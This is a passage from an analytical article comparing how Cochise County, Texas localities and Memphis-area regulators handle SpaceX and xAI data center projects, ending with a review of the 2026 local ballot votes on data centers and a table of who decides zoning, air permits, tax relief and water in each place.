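The conditions let county staff add land to the approved 747 acres without another commission vote if the change would not make things noticeably worse for neighbors. SpaceX owns or is buying about 1,351 acres. Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026) reported on December 5 that the company had filed a revised, 175-page application for the larger area after the November 27 deadline for written comments. Residents complained that they'd had no formal chance to respond, though they can still speak at the hearing.

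Taylor's staff judged the project on ten points. They found that it met six and partly met two, and that the other two did not apply. They conceded that dust and noise "are incapable of being fully mitigated" at this scale. They counted more than 1,000 public comments and called the response "overwhelmingly opposed," but still listed public input among the points the project met. They may have been judging whether the county had consulted people rather than whether people wanted the project.

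### The attorney general's request for a delay

On November 19, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the commission to postpone its vote until state and federal agencies finished their reviews. She argued that the project could use nearly 20 percent of Arizona's generating capacity and strain the local groundwater, Giella reported. She also raised concerns about traffic, emergency services and wildlife. If the commission approved the project anyway, she wanted the permit to take effect only once SpaceX had every state and federal approval.

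SpaceX replied on November 24 in a letter from Sheila McCorkle, the executive who in August had refused to give Brownsville's commissioners 72 hours to deliberate. She argued that the county was deciding only how SpaceX could use the land. The Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, would still have to approve the power agreement, and other agencies would rule on floodplains, dust, stormwater and the highway entrance. Postponing the hearing "would not produce them sooner; it would only push them later," she wrote, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026).

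McCorkle is right that the vote would not settle those other questions. But a county has more bargaining power before it approves a project than after, and the reviews might reveal a problem that calls for another condition. Mayes's second proposal would prevent SpaceX from building before it had every approval, without delaying the hearing. The planners' conditions are weaker because they make only the power connections depend on outside confirmation.

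SpaceX accepted all six recommendations from the county's emergency planning committee, agreed to pay for an independent review of its traffic study, and supported making its water commitments enforceable for the life of the project. It also promised to consult Fort Huachuca, an Army post that tests electronics in the area.

### SpaceX's promises and its application

SpaceX had to submit a detailed application, so outsiders could compare its publicity with its own figures. Nicholas De Leon, the editor of Tucson Daily Brief, made that comparison in an article he edited from an AI model's draft.

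SpaceX advertised "no industrial water use" for the Arizona project. The application estimates 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, or about 6,000 to 9,000 gallons a day, mostly for drinking water and restrooms. The estimate is low because SpaceX plans to use dry cooling. It excludes construction, a one-time fill of 3 to 6 million gallons for the cooling loops, and the water that power stations would use to generate the project's electricity. At Starbase, a much smaller data center could evaporate up to 3.9 million gallons a day if SpaceX chose cooling towers.

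The company also said that residential electricity rates could fall by up to 40 percent, though its application gives a range of 10 to 40 percent. The local cooperative wrote that the benefits "are not guaranteed." They depend on state approval and on agreements that the parties are still negotiating. SpaceX's promise to pay about $3.6 billion for grid upgrades is firmer, because the application lists the upgrades and the company would have to prepay.

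SpaceX's claim that there would be "no gas plant" is true only of its own site, where it plans to use gas generators only for backup. Occhino reported that SpaceX expected the neighboring Apache Generating Station, which burns coal and gas, to grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. Two days later, McCorkle wrote that the station had no direct contract to serve the data center, and that SpaceX and a cooperative would buy power from across the western grid. Residents therefore can't tell which power plants would supply the data center or who would breathe the extra pollution, whereas at Starbase the main source of pollution is on the site.

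The application projects about 1,000 permanent jobs, including contractors. That is $50 million of investment per job, almost the same as at Starbase.

### Opposition in Cochise County

Nearly 300 people attended Mayes's town hall on December 3 (Mendoza, 2026, *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center*). More than 40 spoke, and most opposed the project. Mayes said her office would help draft a bill to temporarily halt new data centers statewide, which the legislature could consider in January. She also wanted residents to be able to vote on data centers, which would require a new state law (Tucson Daily Brief, 2026, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*).

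The county's files contain 2,672 pages of letters against Colossus 3 and 216 pages in favor. Page counts are a crude measure of opinion, but residents have had a lot to say, and a public body must at least receive their letters.

In its comments, the City of Willcox did not oppose the project but asked SpaceX to offset twice the water it used by paying to reduce farm pumping nearby. State wildlife officials asked the company to avoid building from October through March, when tens of thousands of sandhill cranes winter in the area. They also asked it to bury power lines where possible, because cranes can fly into them. The planners included neither wildlife request in their conditions.

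This opposition may not change the result. Three state lawmakers asked the commission to approve the project as submitted. The commission's decision is final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors. On December 1, the board voted 3-0 to send Mayes a letter saying her request merited "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" from outside the county, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026).

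The supervisors cut a sentence about the county's duty to weigh the economic benefits, perhaps to avoid appearing to prejudge an appeal. But opponents would still face a board that had just turned down their most powerful ally.

### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024, before SpaceX owned it, xAI started running gas turbines without an air permit at its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, on the grounds that they were temporary. The Shelby County Health Department, which was responsible for deciding on a permit, took public comments and held a hearing.

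Opponents photographed 35 turbines on the site in spring 2025. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it planned to sue under the Clean Air Act. The department approved 15 turbines in July. The approval limited emissions and required pollution controls, but the turbines had already been running for about a year.

xAI then expanded across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators also let it run turbines as temporary equipment without an air permit. Opponents who had spent a year pressing officials in Memphis had to start again with a different agency under different rules. In 2026 the NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines.

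Neither city was a company town, yet xAI got its turbines running before residents could effectively object. SpaceX at least had a permit for its Starbase turbines two months after registering them. But the Memphis department held a public hearing on xAI's permit, while TCEQ held none for Starbase.

### Refusals and a quick agreement in Texas

In February 2026 the city council of San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, rejected a $1.5 billion data center. It could do so because the developer needed the council to change the land's permitted use.

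Brownsville's 90-day moratorium came too late to affect SpaceX. It took effect in early November, Occhino reported, more than two months after the site was no longer under the city's jurisdiction.

Brazoria County, on the coast south of Houston, has refused a tax abatement, as Cameron County did in November.

Grimes County, by contrast, agreed to incentives for TeraFab, SpaceX's $55 billion chip plant. The county's notice of a public hearing and the groundbreaking both came in 2026, so SpaceX did not need a city full of its own employees to get a deal quickly. Over 35 years, the company's payments to the county would add up to:

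- $10 million + 35 × $20 million = $710 million.

That is about 1.3 percent of the planned investment, before allowing for inflation. Whether or not the bargain was good, Grimes County officials could reject it without opposing their own employer. Officials in an independent county can still offer generous terms to win a large project, particularly if they expect it to go to another county otherwise.

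### The 40 of 41 ballot measures

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same total, using figures from Ballotpedia and results CNBC gathered. Occhino's earlier count of 37 out of 38 covered only contests with complete results.

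The total combines several kinds of vote:

- Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.
- Voters defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers.
- In the one exception, Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected an extra review for certain industrial projects, including data centers.

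Ballotpedia counted each measure separately, even when several were in the same community. Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for four of the 13 defeats because it voted separately on rezoning four properties, according to Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Some of the votes, including several in Illinois, were advisory, so officials could legally ignore them.

The breakdown is less certain than the total. Ballotpedia counted three full bans in Ohio, but *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed five communities there that approved "outright bans."

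The places that voted on data centers were not a random sample. A measure often reaches the ballot because residents are already angry about a project, while communities that welcome a data center have little reason to hold a vote. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and the rest were in nine other states, none of them Texas or Arizona. An NBC News exit poll, which is better evidence of national opinion, found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, Stanciuc reported.

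Voters in some other cities have much more power over large developments than Starbase voters do. In Grove City, Ohio, voters passed a rule requiring public votes on certain large developments, including those that cover more than 50 acres or need at least 20 megawatts. SpaceX's Starbase project would far exceed both limits, but Starbase voters generally can't put such a rule on the ballot. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a Meta data center, whereas Starbase has no recall elections.

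### Who decides in each place

These cases are too few and too different from one another to isolate the effect of Starbase's status as a company-run city. Cochise County has zoning powers that Texas counties lack, and its project would use the public grid. The San Marcos developer, unlike SpaceX, had no rocket business already employing thousands of people nearby. Refusals also attract more news coverage than routine approvals, so well-known cases probably overstate how often local governments reject such projects.

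The cases show that independent governments can refuse a project, bargain over it or welcome it, and that the state decides how much power they have. The table compares the four main decisions. Its Arizona column includes conditions that the Cochise commission has not yet adopted.

| Decision | Starbase | Ordinary Texas city | Unincorporated land in Texas | Cochise County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City commission, with two SpaceX employees among its three members | City council, usually after a planning commission's review | None in most places | Planning commission, with appeal to the supervisors |
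| Air permit | TCEQ | TCEQ | TCEQ | Separate from the county's vote |
| Tax relief | City and county each decide on their own taxes; the county has refused | City and county each decide on their own taxes | County decides on its own taxes | Not part of the December 9 vote |
| Water | No supplier or limit announced | City or its utility can set terms for supplying water | Mainly up to the water supplier or groundwater district | No new wells and no groundwater for cooling, if the commission adopts the conditions |
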